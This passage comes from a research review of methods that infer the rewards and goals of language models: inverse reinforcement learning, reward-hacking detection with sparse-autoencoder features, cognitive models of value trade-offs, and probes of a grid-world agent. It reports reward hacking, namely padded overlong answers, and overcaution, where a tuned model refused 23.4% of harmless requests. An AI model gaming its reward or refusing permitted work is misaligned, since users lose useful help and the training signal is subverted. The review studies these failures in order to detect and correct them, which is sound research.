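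This success shows that the inferred reward and the training reward had similar effects on a new model. Bou and colleagues take it as strong evidence that they recovered the model's true objective, but the log-ratio reward would, in principle, turn a reference model into any chosen tuned model, whether or not the tuned model represents a goal. Their results were weaker for helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. The inferred reward ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly for the 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

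### Detecting reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the reward's designers did not intend. For example, a model might pad its answers because the reward model scores long ones higher. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use an inferred reward to look for such behaviour. For each prompt, they take one reply from the tuned model and four from the reference model, and train a network to pick out the tuned model's reply. An ideal network would output the log ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The method therefore estimates the log-ratio reward from samples alone, which is useful when the models' probabilities are not available.

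They tested the method with five known reward models, mainly on Llama-2-7B. The rank correlation between the inferred and training rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards preferred the same reply in 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs. They then used the inferred reward to tune a new model and asked GPT-4 to compare its replies with those of the original tuned model. The new model won 48.1% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 had no overall preference. A model trained to imitate the original won 38.5%, and one trained with DPO won 49.6%. DPO reproduced the behaviour slightly better without a separate reward, so the reason to infer a reward would have to be that it is easier to interpret.

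To make it readable, Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a network's internal activity in terms of a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. The reward then becomes a sum of contributions:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $c$ is a constant. To find the features linked to hacking, they took a small set of replies labelled as hacked and looked for features that made unusually large contributions to the reward there. For models that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. For overcautious models, they found 19, including ones for standard refusal phrases.

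The next table shows how well three scores separate hacked replies from ordinary ones. Each number is the chance that a hacked reply scores higher than an ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Kind of hacking | Training reward | Simple rule, such as length | Hacking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially flawed reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

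The hacking features did best in every case, but they also had the benefit of the labelled examples. The comparison does not include the obvious input-output alternative, a classifier trained on the same examples. The method also needs about 100 to 500 labels per kind of hacking, which makes it less useful for habits that nobody has noticed yet.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on the hacking features. It refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about nine in ten harmful ones. This supports the explanation more strongly than detection does, because changing the suspected part of the reward changed behaviour as expected. However, the features belong to the analyst's reward network, so the experiment does not show that the language model represents caution or length as a goal.

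### Models with a few named values

Another way to get a readable reward is to decide in advance which values it can contain. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that cognitive scientists developed to explain why people are polite. In a typical scenario, someone asks an expert baker about a cake that the baker would rate one star out of five. The language model chooses the baker's answer from four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

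The cognitive model gives each answer $u$ a total value, based on the baker's true opinion $s$:

$$U(u,s) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\, U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\, U_{\text{pre}}(u,\phi)$$

The first term is high if a listener could work out the true opinion from the answer. The second is high if the answer makes the listener believe the opinion was favourable. The third is high if the speaker seems to have a particular balance $\phi$ between being informative and being kind, where $\phi = 1$ is purely informative. The speaker then chooses among the answers as a Boltzmann-rational agent would.

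Eight answers for each of five ratings make a table of 40 probabilities. The cognitive model replaces this table with five fitted numbers: the three weights, $\phi$, and a number for how reliably the speaker picks the best answer. The model also takes as input which descriptions are true of which ratings. Murthy and colleagues found this by asking the language models separately.

They fitted the model to several proprietary systems, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Versions that reasoned briefly before answering had a $\phi$ about 0.23 higher than versions that did not, so they presented themselves as more informative. Telling the systems to be informative or kind also shifted the fitted values as expected. The effect was much larger than in people, whose $\phi$ was 0.49 when trying to be informative and 0.37 when trying to be kind.

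On held-out answers, the fitted numbers gave an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for numbers chosen at random. Random numbers are an easy baseline to beat, so a comparison with a small decision tree fitted to the same answers would better test whether the named values add anything to a description of how inputs map to outputs.

Murthy and colleagues also followed two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while tuning them. The weights changed most in the first quarter of tuning, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback data. Two models tuned on the same feedback could therefore end up with different weights, so the training reward alone would not have predicted how the models traded off these values.

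The fitted numbers are easier to interpret than a reward network, but they describe only this kind of conversation. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the values come from studies of people and may not best describe language models. The fitting procedure will assign weights to honesty and kindness even if the language model follows some other rule.

### Evidence from inside a language model agent

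When an agent makes a bad move, its behaviour alone may not show whether it has a different goal or a false belief about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence inside the model. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, which had to reach a goal square in a grid described as text. They did not infer a reward. They thought language model agents were unlikely to meet the assumptions that would let behavioural experiments identify one, such as optimal behaviour and perfect generalisation.

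The agent chose a best move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference. But when a grid contained a key and no door, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. A reward for reaching the goal square would not predict this. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

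Arghal and colleagues then trained *probes*, small networks that extract information from a model's internal activity. The probes identified the contents of about 70% of the cells in the grid, and their estimates of the goal's position were within two cells on average. The researchers used the probes' outputs to reconstruct the agent's apparent map and worked out the best moves on it. On average across conditions, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map.

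These mistakes may therefore come from false beliefs about the grid rather than from a different goal. But a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right, so the 57.9% should be compared with the figure for such maps. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstructed one did.

The probes also provided some evidence of planning. Using the model's activity before it began reasoning, they predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Predictions from its activity after reasoning were better for the first move but worse for five or more moves.

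To test whether the internal map causes the agent's moves, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the model gave its move. The probes therefore found information in the network, but the researchers did not establish that the agent used it in that form. The prompt also gave the goal's position, so a record of that position may show only that the model retained information from the prompt.

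### Size and age of the models

| Study | Models | Years of release |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 million and 410 million parameters | 2023 |
| Patel and colleagues | 135 million to 410 million | 2023–2025 |
| Bou and colleagues | 70 million to 8 billion | 2023–2024 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly 7 billion | 2023 |
| Murthy and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion, and proprietary models of undisclosed size | 2024–2025 |
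| Arghal and colleagues | About 20 billion | 2025 |

None of these studies tested a frontier system from 2026. The closest evidence comes from the politeness study, which tested proprietary models that newer ones have since replaced. Outsiders cannot compare the weights fitted to those models with the rewards used to train them. The other IRL methods also need replies from the model as it was before tuning, and companies seldom release that version of their proprietary systems. Patel and colleagues leave models with more than 70 billion parameters to future work.
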